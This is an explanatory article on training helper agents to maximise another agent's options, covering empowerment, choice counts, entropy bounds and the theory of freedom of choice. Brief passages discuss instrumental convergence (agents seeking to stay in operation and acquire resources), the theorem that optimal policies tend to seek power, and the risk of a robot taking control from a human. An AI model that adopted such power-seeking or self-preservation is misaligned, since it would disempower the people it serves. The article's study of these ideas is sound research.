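# Helping other agents by counting their options: choice counts, reachable states and sampled goals as substitutes for empowerment

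## What problem do these measures address?

An artificial agent can learn to help another agent without learning what that agent wants. Its designers reward it for the options the other agent has, rather than for finishing a task. These options are the places the other agent can still reach or the outcomes it can still bring about. The best-known formal measure of them is empowerment, which uses information theory to measure, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so researchers who train helpful agents often use measures that take less.

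*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) gives a simple example in which a helper and an assisted agent are on opposite sides of a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The assisted agent can collect an apple beyond the door, but the helper's reward doesn't refer to the apple, and the helper can't know whether the assisted agent wants to come through. Standing on the switch is still a sensible choice, because the assisted agent needs the door open if it wants to pass and loses nothing if it wants to stay.

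### Why the helper may not know the goal

If the helper had the assisted agent's reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for that agent, its designers could simply give the helper the same reward as the assisted agent. Artificial agents sometimes come with such a function, but people do not. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that human goals may be ambiguous, hard to express in full, or even contradictory. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may act in ways that poorly serve their own stated goals, may not know what their goals are, and may change their preferences.

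The usual remedy is to infer the goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain what someone did. In an assistance game, human and machine maximise a shared reward whose parameters only the human knows, so inferring them is part of the machine's task. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on expert demonstrations, which are hard to collect in quantity, and several reward functions often fit the same demonstrations equally well. Another difficulty in the door example is that a competent agent's behaviour depends on whether the helper opens the door, so there is no expert behaviour to learn from until the helper already knows how to help. Franzmeyer and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving inverse reinforcement learning out of their comparisons.

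A narrower kind of inference starts from a list of candidate goals and updates the probability of each one as the assisted agent moves. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *AvE* that this can fail in several ways. The list may be too long for a few movements to identify the goal, or it may omit the true goal, so that the helper can only settle on a wrong one. The assumed link between goals and behaviour may also be mistaken, since such models usually treat people as noisily rational optimisers, which they are not. An error can also cut off the evidence that would correct it. In their simulations, a mistaken helper sometimes moved a block on top of the true goal, and the simulated human then waited beside the block and revealed nothing more. Inference was still the better method when the list was short and correct.

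Their illustration has four doors. A person wants to reach C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that attends to the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because A is too small for the person, and D closed because D leads to the same place as C. The helper therefore needs to measure the different outcomes the person can reach, rather than count open doors.

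### Actions, outcomes and bits

Most of this work uses a Markov game, a model in which several agents act in one environment. The environment is in some state $s$. At each time step every agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ and receives a reward $r_i$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

A policy $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

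$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The two-agent version in Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, makes plain where the helper comes in. Write $a$ for the assisted agent's action and $b$ for the helper's. Averaging over what the helper does leaves

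$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{helper}}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The helper does not choose $a$, but its policy shapes the table that maps the assisted agent's actions to outcomes. The measures below are meant to reward the helper for improving this table.

Three quantities from information theory describe how good such a table is. Shannon entropy is the uncertainty about a random variable $X$ before anyone observes it:

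$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely locations have 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about $Y$ that disappears once $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Its size depends on how often each value of $X$ occurs. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the most favourable case:

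$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

In communication theory, $X$ is the signal sent, $Y$ is the signal received, and the capacity is the most information $Y$ can carry about $X$. Here $X$ is an action and $Y$ is the resulting state of the world.

Suppose the agent at the door has two actions, stay and go. When the door is shut, both actions leave it in the same room, and the capacity is 0 bits. When the helper stands on the switch, the two actions lead to different places, and the capacity is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by choosing each action half the time. If the helper wanders on and off the switch so that the door is open at random half the time, going works only half the time, and the capacity drops to about 0.32 bits. The agent now reaches capacity by going 40 per cent of the time, because going has become the noisy action.

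### Empowerment

Empowerment applies this capacity to sequences of actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that would serve any organism or machine without a redesign for each task. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in the bank seemed to them to have something in common, namely that each leaves its owner with more it can do. They also had a precedent from the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. A bare count of actions would not do as a general measure, though, since different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is instead

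$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s),$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the state after the last of them, and the maximum runs over all ways of distributing probability among the sequences. In the original definition the final term is the agent's own sensor reading, so that influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. Work on assistance usually substitutes the state.

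The maximising distribution is used only to score the state and does not describe what the agent does or should do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff but never jumps. The definition also fixes each action sequence in advance, so the agent cannot react to events along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far and the whole path counts as the outcome. Empowerment under this version is never smaller than under the original.

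When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reproduces the standard example, a walled maze of 10 by 10 cells in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, a cell's empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

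The scores depend a good deal on the horizon $n$, which is a free choice. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny cell with walls just beyond the neighbouring squares scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent can reach all 100 squares of the maze from any starting square, so every square scores $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, and the measure gives a helper no reason to prefer one square over another.

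### What it costs to compute

An exact calculation of empowerment covers every action sequence, and there are $|A|^n$ of these for $|A|$ actions and $n$ steps. The maze agent has five actions, so it has 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 of ten. The exact method in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) repeats the calculation for each state, because the empowerment of one state cannot be derived from that of its neighbours.

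When the results of actions are certain, one can compute the set of reachable states one step at a time, without listing the action sequences. This doesn't work when the results are noisy. The standard tool is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which usually starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It compares the outcomes of each sequence with the average over all of them, raises the probability of the sequences that stand out, and repeats until the result settles. It still needs the outcome distribution of each sequence. One way to avoid evaluating them all is to sample. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) cites earlier work that looked 15 steps ahead with 12 actions at each step, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences, by evaluating a random subset of them.

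Calculating empowerment takes more than computing time. It also requires a model of the environment or a simulator, to predict the results of action sequences that the agent never performs. A helper needs still more information, because the actions are someone else's. Salge and Polani concede that a robot would have to identify the human in its surroundings and know which actions the human can take and how the human perceives the results. Franzmeyer and colleagues treat these requirements as disqualifying, because they wanted a helper that learns only by watching what happens.

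Later methods relax some of these requirements. Du and colleagues list several, including some that learn a lower bound on empowerment without a model of the environment, but judge them all too slow for training with a person in the loop. Myers and colleagues drop the maximum and use the mutual information under the policies the two agents actually follow, which they call effective empowerment. Samples of ordinary behaviour are enough to estimate it, provided they include the person's actions.

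### From one's own options to another's

For its first decade empowerment was mostly a motive for an agent acting on its own behalf. The step to other agents came from game and robotics research; Salge and Polani trace the core of their version to a workshop contribution of 2014. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the idea for the computer-controlled companions that accompany a player through a game. Their companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

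$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}},$$

where the middle term measures how far the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives, and keeps the companion from drifting away. In a small dungeon game, looking two moves ahead, it shot enemies that threatened the player, followed the player through a narrow corridor and kept out of the player's path. With the weight on the player's empowerment set to zero, it stopped protecting the player.

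The authors had to modify the plain formula. When the player had more health than they could lose within the companion's planning horizon, the companion detected no danger and let them take damage. The authors fixed this by making lost health gradually reduce the player's control. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire because it treated being shot by the player as just as likely as any other move, so the authors excluded such shots from its predictions. All of this evidence consists of the authors' observations in scenarios they designed for the purpose.

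Salge and Polani proposed three similar measures for robots, as a formal counterpart to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: the human's empowerment, the robot's own, and a transfer term from the human's actions to what the robot perceives, the reverse of the game companion's. They preferred this direction partly because the other could give the robot an incentive to take control away from the human. In one simulation, a laser blocks a human's way but does not harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only while the human is close enough to use the gap. Positions right beside the human score low because the robot would be in the way. The main limit they acknowledge is the horizon. Such a robot might stop a bullet, but it would need a far longer horizon to accept a restriction now for a benefit much later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower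 Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language-model coding assistants that do not know what the programmer intends.

The substitutes keep the basic idea of empowerment but simplify the calculation, so they take less computation. Discrete choice is the number of states the assisted agent reaches with positive probability after $n$ steps. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that such a measure depends on the assisted agent's states and not on its actions. Entropic choice is the entropy of the later state under the assisted agent's own policy, so it also accounts for how probable each state is. Immediate choice looks only one step ahead, and usually uses the entropy of the agent's next action in place of the entropy of its next state. Outcome variance is for continuous states, which cannot be usefully counted. A program simulates random courses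 of action and measures how widely the end points are spread. The remaining measures use goals but do not require anyone to know the right one. They sample many possible goals, work out how well an agent could do at each from a given state, and average the results.

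## How are another agent's options counted?

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three of these substitutes, called discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice. Each simplifies the one before it, and all three describe where the assisted agent will end up if it keeps behaving as it does now. They take less computation than empowerment because they don't require a search for the best possible way of choosing actions.

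### From a count to an entropy

Let $s$ be the state at time $t$, and let $S_{t+n}$ be the assisted agent's state $n$ steps later. Discrete choice is

$$DC_n(s) = \big|\,\text{range}(S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)\,\big|,$$

where the range of a random variable is the set of values it takes with positive probability, and the bars give the size of that set. Take an agent on an open floor of square cells that can step in four directions or stay put. If it gives every action some probability, its discrete choice is 5 for one step and 13 for two. The option of staying put matters here, because the definition refers to the state after exactly $n$ steps. Without it the agent could reach only 9 cells in two steps, since two moves in a row never leave it on a neighbouring cell.

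When every action has one certain result and the agent has some chance of taking every action, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment. The count is easy to interpret but hard to obtain when there are many states. It also ignores how likely each state is, so a state that the agent reaches once in a thousand attempts adds as much to the count as one it reaches half the time.

Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account:

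$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\log_2 P(s' \mid s),$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s'$ after $n$ steps. The link with the count is a standard inequality, for which Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on lecture notes by a mathematician. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, derives it from the fact that the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

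$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{1}{p(x)} = \log_2|\text{range}(X)|.$$

Entropic choice is a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal only when all the possible values are equally likely. On the open floor, an agent that picks its actions at random has 25 equally likely sequences of two actions. Five of them bring it back to where it started, but only one takes it to the cell two steps north. Its entropic choice is 3.54 bits, while the logarithm of the 13 cells it can reach is 3.70. An entropy of 3.54 bits is equivalent to about 11.6 equally likely cells.

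A helper that raises this lower bound guarantees the assisted agent a minimum number of reachable states, but the two measures can still move in opposite directions. Suppose the agent has two equally likely destinations, so discrete choice is 2 and entropic choice is 1 bit. If a third becomes available and the agent now goes to the first 90 per cent of the time and to each of the others 5 per cent of the time, discrete choice rises to 3 while entropic choice falls to 0.57 bits.

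### Looking one step ahead

Immediate choice sets the horizon to one step and adds an assumption, namely that no two actions available in a state lead to the same next state. If each action also has a single certain result, the next state reveals which action the agent took. The probability of a next state is then just the probability of the action that leads there, and the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the policy:

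$$IC(s) = H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t = s) = H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log_2 \pi(a \mid s).$$

The last expression has no term for the environment, so anyone who knows or can estimate the assisted agent's policy can compute immediate choice without knowing what the actions do. This greatly simplifies the calculation, but it works only under the assumption, which fails if the environment has walls.

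The table gives the one-step measures in different surroundings for the earlier agent, which chooses among four moves and staying put, each with probability one fifth. If the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is. All measures except the count are in bits.

| Surroundings | Reachable cells | Logarithm of the count | Entropy of the next cell | Entropy of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
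| Wall on one side | 4 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Corridor, open at two sides | 3 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 2.32 |
| Dead end with one exit | 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| Shut in on all sides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 |

On the open floor, the assumption holds and the last three columns agree. In the dead end, three of the moves run into walls. Those moves and staying put leave the agent where it is four times out of five, so the entropy of the next cell drops to 0.72 bits. The entropy of the action stays at 2.32 bits, even when the agent is shut in and its actions have no effect.

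Franzmeyer and colleagues call both calculations immediate choice. They compute it from the next states in their gridworld, where the assisted agent moves at random, and from the assisted agent's policy in their other environments. They describe the gridworld as satisfying the assumption, although it has a dead end, where the two calculations give different results. With a uniformly random agent, the entropy of the action would give the helper the same reward wherever anyone stood, so the helper would have nothing to learn from. Success in the gridworld is therefore evidence for the next-state version only. The policy version can work only if the assisted agent behaves differently when its movement is restricted. An agent that has learned not to walk into walls does so, because in a dead end it chooses only between leaving and staying, and the entropy of its action can't exceed 1 bit.

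The size of the gap follows from the definition of mutual information. For an action $A$ and the next state $S'$,

$$I(A; S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S') \le H(A).$$

If the random agent is still in the dead end after one step, an observer can't tell which of four actions it chose, an uncertainty of 2 bits. This happens 80 per cent of the time, so $H(A \mid S')$ is 1.6 bits, the difference between 2.32 and 0.72. The entropy of the action is therefore an upper bound on the agent's one-step influence under its actual policy, and the bound is loose where many actions lead to the same state.

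*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses the same upper bound for coding assistants. The action is the next token, or fragment of text, that the programmer will type. The assistant has no access to the programmer's policy, so the method uses a pretrained language model to estimate the probability of each stretch of existing code. The negative logarithm of that probability is a single-sample estimate of the entropy. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose estimate stays below a threshold, which corresponded to a probability of about 0.8 in the simulated tests. This leaves the programmer at a point where the next token is harder to predict. However, the language model was not given the programming problem, so some text it rated improbable may have followed directly from the problem, with no decision left for the programmer to make.

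### The helper's objective

A score for a single state does not yet tell the helper what to do, because it may take several steps to improve the assisted agent's situation. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore use the score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Let $C(s)$ stand for whichever measure of choice the designers pick. The helper's best policy is the one that maximises the discounted sum

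$$\pi^*_{\text{helper}} = \arg\max_{\pi_{\text{helper}}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t)\Big].$$

The horizon $n$ in the measure sets how far ahead the assisted agent's options are counted, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight the helper gives to options that the agent will have later. Suppose that the agent is in the dead end, where it has 0.72 bits at each step, and that the helper can clear the walls away only by blocking the exit for three steps. The agent has 0 bits during those steps and 2.32 bits at every step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, clearing the walls is worth 16.9 and doing nothing is worth 7.2, so the helper clears them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 0.58 and 1.44, so the helper leaves the agent in the dead end. The measure and its horizon are the same in both cases, so a designer who wants the helper to accept temporary restrictions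 on the agent has to choose a high enough discount factor.

### Leaving out the helper's own variety

Entropy needs a correction when two agents share an environment. The state includes both agents, and the helper influences where the assisted agent goes. A helper that simply maximised the entropy of future states could therefore raise its score by behaving unpredictably, which does nothing for the other agent. Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with this by conditioning on the helper's actions over the same period. If $B_{t:t+n-1}$ is the sequence of $n$ actions the helper takes and $S_{t+n}$ is the state of the assisted agent alone, entropic choice becomes

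$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid B_{t:t+n-1},\, s_t = s).$$

The chain rule for entropy splits this into

$$H(S_{t+n}, B_{t:t+n-1} \mid s_t = s) - H(B_{t:t+n-1} \mid s_t = s).$$

The first term is the joint uncertainty about the assisted agent's state and the helper's actions, and the second subtracts the part that comes from the helper's actions.

Suppose that, in the door example from the first section, the assisted agent always tries to go through and the helper stands on the switch half the time, at random. An observer who doesn't watch the helper can't predict which room the agent will be in, so the plain entropy is 1 bit. Once the observer knows whether the helper was on the switch, the conditional entropy is 0, so the helper's own randomness doesn't raise its score. If the agent instead tries the door half the time, it has 1 bit while the door is open and none while it is shut. A helper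 on the switch at random then scores an average of 0.5 bits, and one that stays on the switch scores the full 1 bit. Without the conditioning, the random helper would have scored 0.81 bits. A drawback of conditioning is that when the agent always goes for the door, the helper scores 0 even if it holds the door open.

Counting states also gives an upper bound on conditional entropy. Galvin gives the bound for a fixed event, which here is one particular sequence of helper actions. Given that sequence, the entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of states still possible. When the helper's actions vary, *Alternative Entropy Bounds for Perfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* (2026) gives the corresponding bound, which averages this logarithm over the action sequences. In the example of the randomly open door, the agent can reach two rooms half the time and one room otherwise, so the average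 logarithm is 0.5 bits, the same as the conditional entropy. Counting every room the agent might end up in would give two rooms, which would suggest 1 bit.

Conditioning removes only the variety that comes from the helper. Uncertainty from a noisy environment, or from a bystander who pushes the assisted agent around, stays in the score. The policy form of immediate choice needs no correction when both agents act at the same time, because the assisted agent can't respond to an action the helper hasn't taken yet.

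### Estimating choice by watching

For small environments, the estimate that Franzmeyer and colleagues use needs little more than a tally. The helper records how often the assisted agent passes from each state $i$ to each state $j$ and turns the tallies $N_{ij}$ into relative frequencies:

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}.$$

These frequencies form a transition matrix $\hat{P}$, with one row for each state the agent may start from. To look further ahead, the method assumes that the helper stays still for the next $n$ steps. This fixes the helper's actions, which provides the required conditioning and lets the same matrix apply at every step. Row $i$ of $\hat{P}^n$ then gives the probability of each state $n$ steps after state $i$. The number of non-zero entries in that row is the discrete choice, and the entropy of the row is the entropic choice. Immediate choice in the gridworld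 requires only the entropy of a row of $\hat{P}$.

A closed corridor of three cells shows the whole procedure. With enough observations of the random agent, the matrix and its square approach

$$P = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&3&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^2 = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}17&7&1\\7&11&7\\1&7&17\end{pmatrix}.$$

After one step, an agent that starts at the left end can be in two cells, and one that starts in the middle can be in three. After two steps, either agent can be in any of the three cells, so discrete choice is 3 for both starting points. Entropic choice still differs, at 1.08 bits for the left end and 1.55 bits for the middle. If the helper blocks the right-hand cell by stepping into it, an assisted agent at the left end can reach only two cells. Its two-step discrete choice falls from 3 to 2 and its entropic choice from 1.08 to 0.90 bits, which gives the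 helper a reason to move out of the way.

One matrix is not enough because, as the blocked cell shows, the helper's position determines which moves succeed. The helper has to keep separate tallies for each position it may occupy, or for each state of a door that it controls. In a maze of 100 cells, this can mean up to 100 matrices of 10,000 entries each. Even so, computing the distribution in one row of $\hat{P}^{10}$ takes at most ten multiplications of a row by a matrix, or about 100,000 elementary multiplications, whereas exact ten-step empowerment would cover nearly ten million action sequences for each cell. The method also doesn't require a record of which actions the agent took.

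Assuming that the helper stays still also causes errors. A helper passing through a corridor counts as blocking it for all $n$ steps, and a helper one step short of the switch gets no credit for being about to open the door. The discounted sum partly corrects this, because the helper gets the higher score once it arrives. But if the agent's path has two doors and the helper can hold only one open at a time, no fixed helper position makes the cells beyond the second door count while the agent is still in front of the first.

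The observations can also mislead. A random agent that spends ten steps in the dead end has about an 11 per cent chance of never choosing the exit, in which case the tally shows no way out. Discrete choice can also count too many states. If something shoves the agent through a gap it could not have passed by itself, that single event creates a non-zero entry in the matrix, and multiplying the matrix by itself adds every cell beyond the gap to the count. Entropic choice gives such an event only a small weight. The tallies record movements but not their causes, which fits Yang and colleagues' observation that states can remain accessible entirely through the efforts of others.

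### Counting by sampling

Researchers counted reachable states before anyone used the count to help another agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used a sampled count to approximate an agent's own empowerment in a Minecraft-inspired world of blocks. The agent could move and could pick up, place or destroy blocks. For each possible next action, it simulated 1,000 random 15-step sequences from the resulting state, counted the different places where they ended and used the logarithm of that count as the action's score. It then chose the action with the highest score.

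Salge and colleagues counted two outcomes as the same if the agent ended in the same place, even if the blocks had changed. This steered the agent towards mobility. If the arrangement of the blocks had counted too, moving a block anywhere would have produced another state. The count also included places from which the agent could not return. For an agent that could not climb, being able to dig down raised the estimate, but the agent usually stayed on the surface because digging would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention the alternative of counting only states from which the agent can return.

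Their world is deterministic, so a sequence that reaches a place once can reach it again, and a single hit is enough to put the place on the list. The sampled count is therefore never too high, but it may miss places. If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the expected number of states found with $m$ samples is

$$\sum_s \Big[1 - \big(1 - p(s)\big)^m\Big].$$

For independent samples, the expected count is exact, although Salge and colleagues present this as an approximation. Only the further step to its logarithm is approximate. With ten equally likely outcomes, 50 samples include 9.9 of them on average. If one outcome has a probability of 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the average falls to 4.6, although all ten are still reachable. Even 1,000 samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing a state that one random sequence in a thousand reaches.

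Sampling thus favours places that many different sequences reach, and brings the count closer to entropic choice. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent with several routes to a place is less likely to lose access to it when one is blocked. The agent also becomes more responsive to nearby changes than to the loss of remote places that it would rarely have found. The method doesn't carry over directly to noisy worlds, where reaching a place once does not show that the agent can reach it at will.

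Sampling also adds random variation to the scores, which matters when two scores are close. In one experiment, lava slowly spread across the blocks. While the lava was still far away, the estimates for all the available actions lay between 55 and 65 reachable places, close enough that a new set of samples could change their order. From the same starting position, agents built islands, dug caves or held the lava back with dams and trenches. As the lava came closer, the differences between good and bad actions grew, and chance mattered less. None of the agents died in about 50 trials.

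Sampling can change which of two actions scores higher. Suppose one action leads to 64 places that the samples always find. Another leads to 60 such places and to ten more, each of which the samples find half the time, independently of the others. The second action is better, with 70 places against 64, but it scores below 64 about 17 per cent of the time and ties about 21 per cent of the time. An agent that compares its next actions once, as the one in the block world does, will therefore sometimes pick the worse one. A helper that learns from many such estimates would average out the random variation, but not the undercount. The second action would still score only 65 on average, which would reduce its advantage from six places to one.

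## Why would more options help an agent whose goals are unknown?

A helper that maximises one of these counts ignores what the assisted agent wants, so its designers need some reason to expect that a higher count will help the agent succeed. Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, a familiar claim in AI safety that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The hypothesis usually serves as a warning about machines, but Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that if most goals require the same means, a helper can supply those means without knowing the goal.

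Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that agents with different goals often need the same means. Keeping many future states within reach is one such means, and they speculate that it is among the most general, because an agent that dies or falls into a trap can reach nothing new, and resources matter largely because they make further actions possible. By this reasoning, a helper that widens the set of states another agent can reach will help it under most goals, though not all.

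The philosopher John Rawls gave an older version of the first step. He held that a rational person wants certain "primary goods", such as liberties and income, whatever else they want. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. If two people own identical bicycles but one of them is disabled, they will not be equally able to move about. Counts of reachable states avoid this objection because they measure where a particular agent can get to rather than what it owns.

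The door example from the first section doesn't need the hypothesis, because opening the door takes nothing away from the assisted agent. The argument matters when the helper has to give up some of the agent's options to create others, as when it can hold only one of two doors open.

### The theorem on keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the result that supports the second step. It examines which actions are optimal under most reward functions for a single agent in an environment with finitely many states, each with a reward.

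A small case shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. On the left is room X, which it can never leave. On the right is room Y, where it can stay for good or go on to room Z and stay there. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of X and Y makes right strictly better, because staying in Y is now worth what staying in X was, and staying in X is worth only what staying in Y was. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left. Room Z can only add to the number that favour right. For example, if the only reward is a 1 in one of the four places, it favours left when it is in X and right when it is in Y or Z. At the fork it makes no difference, because the agent collects it either way.

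For the general statement, let $F_a$ be the set of futures open to the agent if it takes action $a$ in its present state, where each future records the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. The theorem has two conditions:

- $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$, which means that exchanging certain states in pairs turns every future in $F_{a'}$ into one in $F_a$.
- The agent can reach the states behind $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of these two actions, or an action with the same effect. Otherwise the exchange might make some third action the best one.

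The conclusion concerns the orbit of a reward function $R$, which is the set of all reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. For every $R$ and every discount factor,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : a \text{ is optimal, } a' \text{ is not}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : a' \text{ is optimal, } a \text{ is not}\}.$$

This is what "most" means in the theorem. The environment may be random, but Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness makes such copies hard to find.

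One side can have more states than the other and still not meet the first condition. Suppose left leads to a hall with two rooms, and right leads to a landing with three ledges, each of which drops into the same pit. The agent can stay in either room or in the pit, but not in the hall, on the landing or on a ledge. One step after the hall it can be in two states, and one step after the landing it can be in three, so counting only one step ahead favours right. But neither side contains a copy of the other. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the places where it can stay matter. Left has two and right has one, so a companion theorem by Turner and colleagues favours left.

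### From most reward functions to one agent

The theorem does not include a helper, but one can apply it by treating the helper's behaviour as part of the environment and asking which of two situations the assisted agent would pick if it could choose. This comparison leaves out bystanders, who may lose options as the assisted agent gains them. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power over its environment will disempower others.

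The theorem does not settle what a particular agent needs. An agent that wants to be in room X gains nothing from Y and Z, however many reward functions favour them. The theorem counts reassignments of reward regardless of how likely each one is, so a helper that is 90 per cent sure the agent wants X should send it left. Turner and colleagues also note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. The inequality does hold for actual probabilities if the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, because reordering them then does not change their joint probabilities. Human goals hardly meet those conditions. In the video game Pac-Man, by Turner and colleagues' argument, most reward functions favour staying alive over dying at once, since death leads to a single final state and survival to thousands of others, but most of those reward functions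 look nothing like the game's score.

The assisted agent also has to be good at using its options. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues give an example where this matters. An agent can go left or right, and then has an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of them lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent can choose among three outcomes on the right and two on the left, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The left side offers that agent more, so a helper that counted outcomes and steered it right would leave it worse off. At the extreme, an agent that acts at random gets the average reward on either side if all rewards follow the same distribution, so it gains nothing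 from having more outcomes. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume an agent between optimal and random, which takes better actions with higher probability.

### Can one measure freedom by counting?

Economists had asked whether the number of options is a sensible measure of freedom long before anyone trained a helper on it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, took a menu to be a finite set of options from which a person will pick one, and laid down three axioms for comparing menus:

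- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, does not change how they compare.

Together with transitivity, these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by their number of items. Suppose one menu has steak and lamb and another has risotto and salad. By the first axiom, steak alone ties with risotto alone, and adding lamb to both keeps the tie, so steak and lamb tie with risotto and lamb. Lamb alone also ties with salad alone, and adding risotto to both shows that risotto and lamb tie with risotto and salad. By transitivity, the two original menus tie. The same steps work for larger menus of equal size. For menus of different sizes, the second axiom ranks lamb and risotto above lamb alone. Adding salad to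 both shows that lamb, risotto and salad beat lamb and salad, and therefore beat every other menu of two, since all menus of two tie.

Pattanaik and Xu regarded the rule as naive. Sen (1990), in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, replied to the essays in the same journal issue, and in the debate that followed he criticized the rule for ignoring what options are worth. In his example, a man wants to walk home. Under the first axiom, he has as much freedom if he may only hop home on one leg as if he may only walk, which Sen calls absurd. The second axiom is hardly more plausible, since permission to hop adds nothing of value for someone already free to walk.

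The third axiom ignores how similar the options are. A menu with only lamb stew ties with a menu with only risotto. If we add a second lamb stew, with one more carrot in it, to both menus, they must still tie, although one now offers two nearly identical stews and the other offers a stew and a risotto. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, cites a proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to look at the characteristics of the options instead of their number.

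Foster also found that the most important axiom is the one that treats all single items as equal, because counting in some form survives when the other two are weakened. If adding a second item only has to leave a menu no worse, the axioms allow one other ranking, in which all menus tie. If one also drops the part of the third axiom about removing items, the possible rankings count items up to some limit and ignore the rest. Foster concludes that objections to counting carry little weight if nobody has another way to tell the options apart, but that someone who knows the person's preferences would have to explain why those preferences should not matter. A helper is usually between these two cases, because it doesn't know the goal but its designers often know which outcomes are similar.

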